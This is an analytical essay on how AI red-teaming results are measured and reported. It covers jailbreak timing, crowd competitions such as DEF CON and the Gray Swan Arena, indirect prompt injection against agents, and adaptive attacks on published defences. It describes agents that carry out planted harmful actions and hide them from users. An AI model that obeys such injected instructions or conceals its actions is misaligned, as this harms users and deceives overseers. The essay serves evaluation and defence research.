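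The developer could probably recover the missing numbers easily, since the conversations run through its own servers. Publishing them would also be fairly safe. OpenAI has good reason to withhold a working attack, which could help criminals, but a line such as "six experts, 200 hours, 1,900 attempts" would not help anyone break a system. Yet Ahmad and colleagues' list of what a developer might disclose includes the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples, but not the hours or the number of attempts.

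In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found the same lack of detail in the public reports on their six exercises. Developers had published examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the exercises, and a full set of attacks for one, the Anthropic crowd study. They often gave few details of their repairs, so it was hard to tell whether the repairs had worked. All six exercises revealed problems, but no developer cancelled a release as a result.

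Feffer and colleagues ask in their review's subtitle whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They argue that red teaming comes close to this when companies and officials offer such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every worry about AI. They also point out that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from recommending a halt, and that an external team often has no power to impose one.

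No release was cancelled, but this only weakly supports the argument. The developers may have fixed the faults well enough, or they may never have intended to let the results change their plans, and the public record doesn't show which. The review also gives good evidence against dismissing red teaming, since in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

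A list of findings is enough for a team that only wants to fix faults, but not for a company that cites the exercise as evidence of safety. The review lists questions for organisers about the version tested, the threat model, the team's composition, the time allowed and the resources used. A question about the number of attempts, including failures, would be a useful addition.

### Expert time to first success

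Small teams find it hard to measure how often attacks succeed, but they can measure how long an expert from a stated group, with stated access, needs to achieve a stated goal. This is useful because a determined attacker cares more about the work required than about the share of attempts that fail. Organisers have to define success before timing starts and record the time spent by people who never succeed.

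Suppose five experts attack the shop assistant. Three obtain another customer's address after two, four and six hours, and the other two give up after ten hours each. The average time among those who succeeded is four hours, but that leaves out the 20 hours spent by the two who gave up. If the chance of success per hour is constant and the same for everyone, the right estimate of the average time to success is the total time divided by the number of successes, which is 32 / 3, or about 10.7 hours.

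The best-known figures of this kind come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published in December 2025. The Institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Finding and applying a public attack on the first system took ten minutes of expert time. The testers had to develop a new attack for the second, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks performed similarly.

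The comparison thus rests on two systems, and the institute doesn't say how many experts took part. The number matters because times to first success vary greatly by chance. If two experts attack equally hard systems, each with the same constant chance of success per minute, the probability that one takes at least r times as long as the other is

2 / (1 + r)

For r = 42, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, this is 4.7%. If one expert tested each system, the times alone would be only modest evidence of any difference. The types of attack are better evidence, since a public attack worked on the first system while the second required a new one. The second system was probably harder to attack, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain. Assuming a constant chance of success over time, as before, ten successful experts per system would be enough to estimate each average time to within a factor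 of about two.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Two systems can't support that claim, because the institute doesn't say they came from the same developer, and results differ widely between developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reported about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's. A single model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests.

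Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on what the attackers already know, and he noted that they devise more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve. A system that takes seven hours to break one year might take the same team an hour the next, even if the system hasn't changed. The times also measure only how long it takes to discover an attack. Once somebody publishes it, the next person can copy it in minutes, as the ten-minute result shows. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but a novice who can copy a published attack avoids that work.

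The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. This is a strong result for a small team, because showing that a universal jailbreak exists in a system takes only one example and no sampling plan.

### How far two teams would agree

A single team's report can't show what another team would have found. Software usability researchers have studied this question since the 1990s by asking several people to look for problems in the same program and comparing their lists. Different people tend to find different problems, which is known as the evaluator effect.

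The usual measure is any-two agreement, which is the number of problems that both evaluators in a pair found divided by the number that at least one of them found, averaged over all pairs. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies and found agreement from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among novice and experienced evaluators, in simple and complex systems, and for minor and severe problems.

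Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* later collected 33 results, with a median agreement of 27%. The lowest was 4%, from a 1998 study in which four teams tested a calendar program. Between them they reported 162 problems, only one of which all four teams reported.

Evaluators agree more when they watch the same recorded sessions. Sauro reports a median agreement of 59% in such studies. In one of them, *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched four videotaped sessions and found 93 problems. All four found 20% of the problems, while 46% were each found by only one evaluator. They agreed more on severe problems. All four found 41% of these, and 22% were each found by only one evaluator.

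Watching the same recording is like reviewing the same transcript of an attack. Independent red teams are more like the evaluators who ran their own tests or inspections, and in Sauro's table the median agreement in those studies is only 17%. If two teams each found ten problems in the shop assistant and agreed that much, they would share about three, and the second team would add about seven that the first had missed.

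The usability figures aren't estimates for AI red teams, which might agree with each other more or less than usability evaluators do. A calendar program behaves the same way for every evaluator, but a language model may refuse one team's prompt and accept the identical prompt from another, which would lower agreement. However, what counts as a usability problem is often a matter of opinion, and a clear success criterion for red teams, such as whether another customer's address appeared in an email, would remove some of that disagreement.

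Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the effect to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Feffer and colleagues found much the same faults in AI red teaming. A written threat model should therefore help, but one team would probably still not be enough. In usability research, the effect remained substantial even with the cognitive walkthrough, which has a strict procedure. Hertzum and Jacobsen's simplest remedy is to use several evaluators.

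Measuring agreement between AI red teams also requires deciding when two findings are the same. If one team uses a planted invoice to obtain an address and another uses it to obtain an order history, their findings could count as one weakness or two leaks. Only one of the studies Sauro reviewed explained how it matched findings, so part of the spread from 4% to 75% may come from differences in matching.

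## Records of large public campaigns

Large campaigns log failed attempts, which small exercises usually leave out, so their organizers can publish success rates. But those rates depend heavily on the rules of each event.

### The 2022 crowd study

Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers there earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so the model had two chances to fail. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded, although other reviewers who read a sample often disagreed about which attacks had worked.

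Workers on Mechanical Turk earned more by finishing sets faster, and some saved time with templates, such as a request for an insult with blanks for the target group and the insult's first letter. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30.

The researchers assigned workers to models at random, which was a good safeguard against this imbalance because a prolific worker's habits would tend to affect the results for several models, not just one. The main comparisons also held up when they allowed for differences in the workers' output and skill.

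The attacks were spread unevenly over the twelve models. One model received 17,739 of them, nearly half, because the researchers used those attacks to train the safeguards in six of the others. The researchers could add those six to the study only after collecting some of that data. Workers who stayed on may have become more skilled by then, which would make the safeguarded models look weaker than they were.

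One of the main results was that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. This trend appears in the scores of an automated judge, but the workers' own ratings give it little support. The workers' ratings are the more independent evidence, because the researchers had trained these models to score well with the same judge.

### The DEF CON challenge of 2023

The organisers of the Generative Red Team Challenge, held at DEF CON in August 2023, set 21 goals, whereas Anthropic's instructions had left the goals open. The 21 goals included obtaining a hidden credit card number and making a model get a calculation wrong.

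In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House account of the event, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), lists models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most participants were conference visitors who queued for a turn, and one of the organisers flew in 220 students. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

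The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations. Participants could submit a conversation for grading when they believed they had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, so the success rate was 15.5% of conversations, or 42.3% of submissions.

The slides give the second rate as 45.39%. That would be correct if only 5,953 submissions had received a grade, but this explanation is a guess. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per participant, while the totals imply 7.8. Anyone who needs a rate from this event should calculate it from the totals and state which totals they used.

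The acceptance rate per submission depends partly on how well participants judge their own work. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted. A crowd as careful as the winner would have a much higher acceptance rate even if the models were no easier to attack.

Participants also chose which goals to pursue. They held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 191 about "overcorrection", where a model treats similar questions inconsistently because it is too cautious about a minority group. The credit card goal therefore has about twelve times as much weight in the overall rate as overcorrection, only because participants chose it more often.

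The 15.5% figure is also not the success rate against any particular system. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces parts of the organisers' later transparency report, by Storchan, Kumar, Chowdhury and two colleagues. According to that report, the data have no vendor labels, and the systems were not equivalent. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with additional safety layers around it.

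The 2024 follow-up at DEF CON instead measured success by "flaw reports", which document unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants prepared 200 of these reports on one open model, OLMo, and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. Because participants could make any number of attempts before writing a report, the 200 reports can't be turned into a success rate, but they may be more useful than a success rate to a developer who wants to repair the model.

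### The agent challenge of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents on the Arena, a website for red-teaming contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one scenario, the agent acts as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and must not reveal one patient's records to another. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid from participants.

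Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. The published percentages range from under 4% to 100% because they have different denominators:

| Percentage | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | Successful attempts, out of all attempts |
| 12.7% | Successful attempts, probably out of those submitted for judging |
| 100% | Scenarios in which a model failed at least once, for every model |
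| 20–60% | Scenarios in which a model failed on the first query, using attacks that had already worked |
| Nearly 100% for most models | The same, within ten queries |

The 3.5% comes from Gray Swan (2025), the company that runs the Arena. Its counts for each model add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats. Success rates range from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode to 6.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The company withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at their developers' request.

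*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* defines the success rate as successes divided by user sessions, but it reports an average of 12.7%, which is much higher than that ratio, and doesn't explain the difference. If 12.7% of all chats had succeeded, there would have been about 228,000 successes. The actual number, about 62,000, is 12.7% of about 490,000, so the denominator is probably the number of submissions for judging. A plain average over the 44 scenarios doesn't match the reported figure. The rate was 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat and 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The plain average would therefore be 12.5% with 14 indirect scenarios and 13.0% with 15.

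The gap between 5.7% and 27.1% suggests that agents are much worse at resisting planted instructions, but part of it may come from those attacks having easier goals, because the two kinds of attack used different scenarios.

The 100% means that each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario failed at least once, which is compatible with very low failure rates per attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode had the lowest rate, but it still failed in about 37 of an average of 2,500 attempts per scenario. With 2,500 independent attempts, even a 0.2% chance of failure per attempt would produce at least one failure 99% of the time. The 100% would have been surprising only if some combinations had been almost impossible to break.

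The last two rows of the table concern an attacker who already has a set of working attacks. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks from the challenge and ran them against 19 models, including some that weren't in the challenge. This is a realistic threat model once attacks have spread, but those percentages aren't comparable with the 3.5%, which also counts the failed attempts made while finding the attacks.

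### Chats and submissions in the 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later Arena competition devoted to indirect attacks. The competition lasted three weeks and had 464 participants, 13 models and a prize pool of $40,000. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, but four were a pilot and don't count towards the reported results for each model.

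The paper distinguishes clearly between chats and submissions. In a chat, the participant tries an attack and reads the agent's response. The participant can then submit the attack for judging. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is therefore

8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2% of chats

or

8,648 / 67,634 = 12.8% of submissions.

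The second rate is almost the same as the unexplained 12.7% from 2025, which makes it more likely that the earlier figure also refers to submissions.

The rate per chat is closer to an attacker's chance of success on a single try, but it counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure. Participants presumably did not submit most of those chats because they saw the agent ignore the attack, but some of the attacks may have worked. If 1% of the 203,954 unsubmitted chats would have passed, the rate per chat would rise from 3.2% to 3.9%. The rate per submission covers only the attempts that attackers selected as promising, and seven out of eight of those still failed.

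An attack in this competition usually succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final response. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the response. Under this criterion, an attack failed if the agent disclosed the action, even though a leak would still harm the shop's owner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5% of chats, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of chats and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus concealed the action in only 24% of the chats where it carried it out, which implies that it did so in about 2% of all chats. Gemini's rate was therefore 17 times Opus's on the full criterion, but only about eight times Opus's on the action alone.

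Participants could see the conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any additional filters. Because attackers had this much help, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as rates for deployed systems. The warning is right, but "upper bound" is too strong, because a more skilled crowd with the same information could have had a higher success rate, and a single new idea sometimes raised the rate during the competition itself.

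The judges also saw each attack work only once. When the researchers reran selected successes on the same model, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, whose results were among the more repeatable, the researchers report only that at least half of the attacks worked again. A single failed rerun after a repair therefore doesn't show that the repair worked.

### A few people and a straight line

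The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would reduce the 271,588 attempts to an effective sample of at most about 1,300. The paper's 95% intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use software tools, would then be far too narrow.

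Successes were also concentrated among a few participants in 2025, though the published figures are less complete. The top ten participants, about half a percent of the total, had 8,955 successes, at least 14% of all successes. These campaigns mostly measured what a few dozen dedicated people could do. That may well be the right group to study if the concern is skilled attackers.

Dziemian and colleagues also plotted the running total of successes against the number of attempts for each model. The lines were roughly straight, so the success rate stayed about the same throughout. The lines might have steepened as participants learned, or flattened as they used up the available weaknesses.

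There are several possible explanations. Participants may have learned but then moved on to harder scenarios, so the two effects cancelled out. The organisers also introduced scenarios in waves, which renewed the supply of easy targets. And a success didn't have to involve a new weakness. The organisers removed only identical attacks, so changing one character was enough for an attack to count again. One person submitted 63 successful attacks with nearly the same text, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

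For several models, the line became noticeably steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that participants had found an effective method and were reusing it. A campaign that stopped at 3,000 attempts would therefore have underestimated how vulnerable those models were.

Apart from these bends, the straight lines are good evidence that more attempts by the same crowd would have produced more successes at about the same rate, which for Opus is about five per thousand attempts. The lines are not evidence of how many kinds of weakness remained undiscovered, because a line that counts near-copies can keep rising after the crowd has found the last new kind.

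### Scenarios without a success

In 2025, every model failed in every scenario. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario they were tested on.

The absence of successful attacks on Opus in the other 24 scenarios doesn't show that it was safe in them. Participants made only about 12,000 attempts on Opus, an average of 324 per scenario. With 324 independent attempts and no success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.9%. This is higher than the 0.5% success rate for Opus across all scenarios, so finding no successes in one scenario doesn't show that Opus was safer there than on average. The real bounds are probably weaker, because a few people made most of the attempts and some scenarios must have had fewer than 324.

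Taken together, the 24 clean scenarios are more informative. If Opus had a 0.5% chance of failing on every attempt and each scenario had 324 attempts, the expected number of clean scenarios would be about seven, less than a third of the actual number. Either the scenarios differed a great deal in difficulty, or participants neglected some of them. Publishing the number of attempts for each combination of model and scenario would help determine which explanation is right.

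Opus may well be more robust than the models of 2025, but the fall from 100% to 35% of scenarios is also not good evidence of it. Attackers made nearly eight times as many attempts per scenario against the most robust model of 2025 as against Opus, and the success criterion that year usually didn't require concealment.

### How the rules may have affected the rates

Prizes influence where participants spend their time. In 2025, the organisers' criteria for prizes included the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a given combination of model and scenario. Five participants tied for first place with 924 "unique" successes each. Since there were 44 scenarios and 924 is 21 times 44, these five had probably succeeded in every scenario on 21 of the 22 models, and the ranking probably left out one of the models added late. If so, a second success on the same combination did not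 count in this ranking.

A rule like that would encourage participants to leave a combination as soon as they succeed and to keep trying where they haven't. Difficult combinations would then take up most of the attempts. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt on one combination and a 1% chance on another, and tries each until it works. This takes 10 attempts on average for the first and 100 for the second, so the recorded rate is 2 successes in 110 attempts, or 1.8%, while the average of the two true rates is 5.5%.

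The 2025 counts are consistent with this effect. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest success rates and received about 229,000 attempts between them, compared with 142,000 for the two models with the highest rates. In 2026 the imbalance was reversed, with about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus. Letting participants choose their targets can therefore bias an overall rate in either direction, and readers can't correct for it without the counts for each combination.

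As precautions, the organisers of the 2026 competition gave the models different false names for each participant and made the default model effectively random. Dziemian and colleagues also note that most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and that success rates didn't clearly depend on the number of attackers. This reasonably answers the worry that too few people tried the robust models, but it doesn't address how long those people tried or how skilled they were. Random assignment, as in the 2022 study, would address both, but participants would lose some of the freedom that makes a competition attractive.

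Success rates are also harder to compare when models join late. OpenAI's o3 joined near the end of the 2025 challenge and faced only 13,958 attempts, of which 2.5% succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this rate may be too high. The likely reason is that participants arrived with attacks that had already worked on other models, so they wasted fewer attempts. The rate could also be too low, because participants had less time to find weaknesses specific to o3. In 2026, GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave, so its rate reflects a different mixture of scenarios. Three models that couldn't process images also skipped the eight scenarios in which the agent operates a graphical interface.

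Judging errors may have raised the 2025 rate. Programs, panels of three language models, or both judged each submission first. A participant whose submission failed could appeal, up to a daily limit, to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals could correct wrongly rejected submissions, but participants had no reason to appeal against wrongly accepted ones, so the remaining errors probably overstate the number of successes.

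The researchers checked some submissions by hand and found attacks that had been wrongly counted as successes. In one scenario, the agent's instructions forbade it to speak French. A participant got credit for having it repeat "week-end" a hundred times, which the judge accepted as French. The paper doesn't estimate how common such cases were. If they made up 5% of the successes, the overall rate would fall only from 3.5% to 3.3%.

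The claim that every model failed in every scenario is more sensitive to such errors, because a single attack wrongly counted as successful can make a model appear to have failed in a scenario where it did not. The risk is greatest for o3, against which an average of only eight attacks per scenario succeeded.

### The Arena in October 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first competition on the new site is again about indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are providing $300,000 in prizes, the most so far, and new scenarios are due every week until 2 November. The rules require a human participant to drive each agent under test, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

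Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that the public Arena now offers only models with guardrails. Developers can have models without guardrails tested in private arenas, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. If "guardrails" includes the filters that the organisers of the earlier competition asked vendors to switch off, the new results will come from systems closer to deployed products, but they won't be comparable with the 3.2%.

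The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Fredrikson said that attacks on agents now require much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are able and willing to make them. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community, though he said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of work.

A lower success rate in the new competition could mean that the agents have improved, that the guardrails work, or that some of the best attackers have left. The organisers could partly separate these explanations by including one of the 2026 models, without filters, in a few of the old scenarios. If the new attackers did much worse than the old ones against the same model, the change in attackers would explain at least part of the lower rate.

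## Experiments that compare kinds of attacker

Testing an old model again could show that the attackers have changed, but not why some attackers succeed more often than others. The more successful ones may make more attempts, have more skill, or adapt better to the model's replies. In a public competition, these differences are mixed together. An experiment can separate them by varying one and holding the others fixed, although most published comparisons vary several at once.

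### Conversations against single messages

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, compared human red-teamers with attack programs in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They used four versions of the model Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence, and 240 harmful requests from the public test set HarmBench. Up to three experienced red-teamers could try each request in turn, and each had up to 30 minutes.

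The red-teamers obtained harmful answers to 52%, 75% and 88% of the requests from three of the models. Six automated attacks on the same models succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68% of requests, respectively, even though a request counted as a success if any one of the six worked. The red-teamers succeeded on 70% of requests against the fourth model, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, possibly with different settings.

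The red-teamers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one message. The study is strong evidence that single-message tests miss many successful attacks, but it can't show that people are better attackers than programs that can also hold a conversation. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. They also note that two of the programs had access to the models' internals, which the red-teamers lacked, and that human testing costs orders of magnitude more.

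Scale published 537 of the successful conversations after removing sensitive ones. Successful attacks on the HarmBench requests took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, excluding time spent on failed attempts. In a further test, the red-teamers spent 240 hours in total on 43 biosecurity questions about material that a model had been trained to forget. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, but the red-teamers succeeded on only 22 questions, or about 11 hours of work per success when failed attempts are included.

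### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the developers' own tests, attacks had near-zero success rates against most of these defences, but those tests used fixed lists of attacks or fairly weak attack programs that weren't designed for the defence in question. The new attackers adapted to each defence and had much larger budgets. The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

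A language model trained by reinforcement learning, which improved by trial and error as its attacks earned rewards, attacked four of the defences. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the target do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. A different program, which used the target model's internals, succeeded 96% of the time against RPO.

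Those figures measure different things. An attack on RPO or Circuit Breakers had to draw a harmful answer from the model to succeed, but an attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a set phrase. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test, so they warn that their robustness figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

The other eight defences offer better comparisons. The researchers tested all of them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs a user's task while an attacker tries to plant instructions for something else. A search program could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, using a language model to revise its earlier attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks, had a reported success rate of 2%, and the search program reached 96%. The remaining seven are add-ons that can protect different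 models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
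| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The paper's headline result, a success rate above 90% for most defences, depends partly on the model being defended. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search program's success rate never exceeded 81%. Even without a defence, GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini with most of the defences.

The rows in each column share the same scenarios, attacker and query limit, so comparisons between them are fairly reliable. The Protect AI row is an exception, because the researchers left out goals that its filter made impossible. PromptGuard made no difference to the search program's success on GPT-5 Mini, while Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced it by more than a third. The program had only one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little.

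The fixed attack and the search program faced the same scenarios, but the fixed attack was a single template, while the search program could make hundreds of queries. The gap between their results therefore combines the effect of adaptation with the effect of extra tries. Repeating the template 800 times would have helped to separate the two effects, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommended for new attack methods.

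### Adaptation, skill and extra attempts

OpenAI has since run a cleaner test of adaptation. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had one attacking model make either independent attempts or sequential ones, in which it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. More queries helped in both conditions. But with the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded on more of the test problems, and its advantage tended to grow as the number of queries increased. Because both conditions used the same attacker and the same number of queries, adaptation is the best explanation for the difference.

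The same researchers also gave two attackers equal numbers of queries. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained specifically for red teaming, succeeded more often than the general-purpose GPT-5.5. So skill matters too, at least when the attackers are programs. Both results come from OpenAI, which developed the attackers and also the target in the adaptation test, so independent replication would be valuable.

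Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of how MELON worked. A company that hides its defence from red-teamers may therefore underestimate what an informed attacker could do.

The search program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think that several fresh starts would have helped more than a longer run. That would fit the results of Scale's study, where the best automated attack on one defended model succeeded on 35% of the requests and all six together succeeded on 68%. Different attacks evidently succeeded on different requests, although running six also meant more attempts.

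*AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, points out that a test can overstate robustness if it omits a whole technique, even if the attacker adapts well within the techniques it does use.

### People and programs on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, the participants and the search program attacked the same defended models. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them and the fixed attack in none.

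However, the 100% success rate combines the attempts of up to about 500 people per scenario. One success by anybody was enough, while the program had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search program did better than the other two.

On 29 scenarios, 75% and 69% probably mean 22 and 20 successes. A difference of two successes is far too small to rank a person above a program, especially when the person is the best of three. Reliably detecting a gap of six percentage points would take several hundred scenarios. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The experiment shows that a large, varied crowd could find attacks where one run of a good program failed, but not that a typical participant was better than the program.

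The competition's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. For each of five defences, the organisers ran a scenario with and without the defence on six models. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, the success rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate was 29% without Spotlighting and 44% with it.

Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack, since the rate could have changed for other reasons. Participants may have started with attacks that had already worked on the unprotected version, or the two versions may have attracted different people. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, so participants had a reason to keep submitting shorter ones after their first success.

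Self-selection causes similar trouble in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges hosted by Dreadnode, the security company where the researchers work. When people used automation on a challenge, they eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual work. Automation had the higher rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, so a preference for easy challenges doesn't explain the result.

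But people chose for themselves whether to automate, and those able to write an attack program may also have been more skilled or persistent. Those who automated also made more attempts, averaging 472.5 per automated session compared with 8 per manual session. In over half of the cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, the person had also worked manually.

Successful manual sessions took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. However, Mulla and colleagues partly used the number of requests to decide which sessions were automated, and their initial rules labelled any session with ten or fewer as manual. A program that succeeded on its third try could easily have been labelled manual. They acknowledge this problem, and add that people don't automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes.

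By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had reported that GPT-Red found more working attacks than people did. They used scenarios from the indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it could write only one attack, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios.

This result is good evidence that automated attackers have improved since the search program of 2025, but the attackers weren't compared under matched conditions. The people had competed earlier, for prizes and under the competition's rules. GPT-Red's training also used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that type, which a comparison based on queries doesn't count.

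### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The organisers should assign every attacker the same goals. *Render Before Reading* (2026) comes close to this by calculating every attacker's success rate out of the same 45 combinations of user task and attacker goal. The human attackers, who submitted 2,894 attacks, could try only 42 of the combinations, and the other three counted as failures, so their success rate couldn't exceed 93%.

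Attackers should also have the same access, including what they know about the defence, how much of the target's reply they see and how many messages they may send. In existing exercises, access often differs. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions that people and AI agents receive. People are typically told to draw on their expertise and use a chat window. Agents get more general descriptions of harm and direct programming access to a wider range of systems. Differences between the two groups' published results therefore partly reflect differences in their instructions.

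The same judge also needs to score every attacker, but its errors may still favour one of them. In Scale's study, reviewers rejected 166 of the 630 automated attack results that GPT-4o had accepted as successes. Some attacks produce garbled or irrelevant replies that a judge mistakes for successes, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each attack method.

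Attempts, money and time are more awkward, because a program's attempts are usually cheaper and faster than a person's. Equal numbers of attempts then mean unequal spending. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and makes 20 attempts an hour on the shop assistant, each with a 2% chance of obtaining an address. A program makes attempts for five cents each, with a 0.2% chance:

| Budget for each attacker | Expert: expected leaks | Program: expected leaks |
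|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 2 | 0.2 |
| $500 | 2 | 20 |

The expert finds ten times as many leaks per attempt, but the program finds ten times as many per dollar. If building the program costs $5,000, the expert would find more leaks for the same total budget until that budget reaches about $5,560. The program's 20 leaks might also come from one weakness reached through 20 wordings, while the expert's two might come from different weaknesses.

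A study can log all three budgets and plot success against each, rather than choosing one. It should also compare like units, such as one person with one run of a program, or ten people with ten runs. Variety is harder to match. According to *AutoPI*, researchers either judge variety by looking at the attacks or use sets of strategies that are unpublished or partly specific to the target, so nobody can compare coverage between methods.

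### A large static test set or a small adaptive team

The experiments give little reason to trust a near-zero score on a static test. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate with every defence and with no defence, while the search program's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. The fixed attack was a single template, and a large, varied set might have succeeded more often. But that set would still contain only attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. The developers' own tests had also produced near-zero rates for most of the twelve defences.

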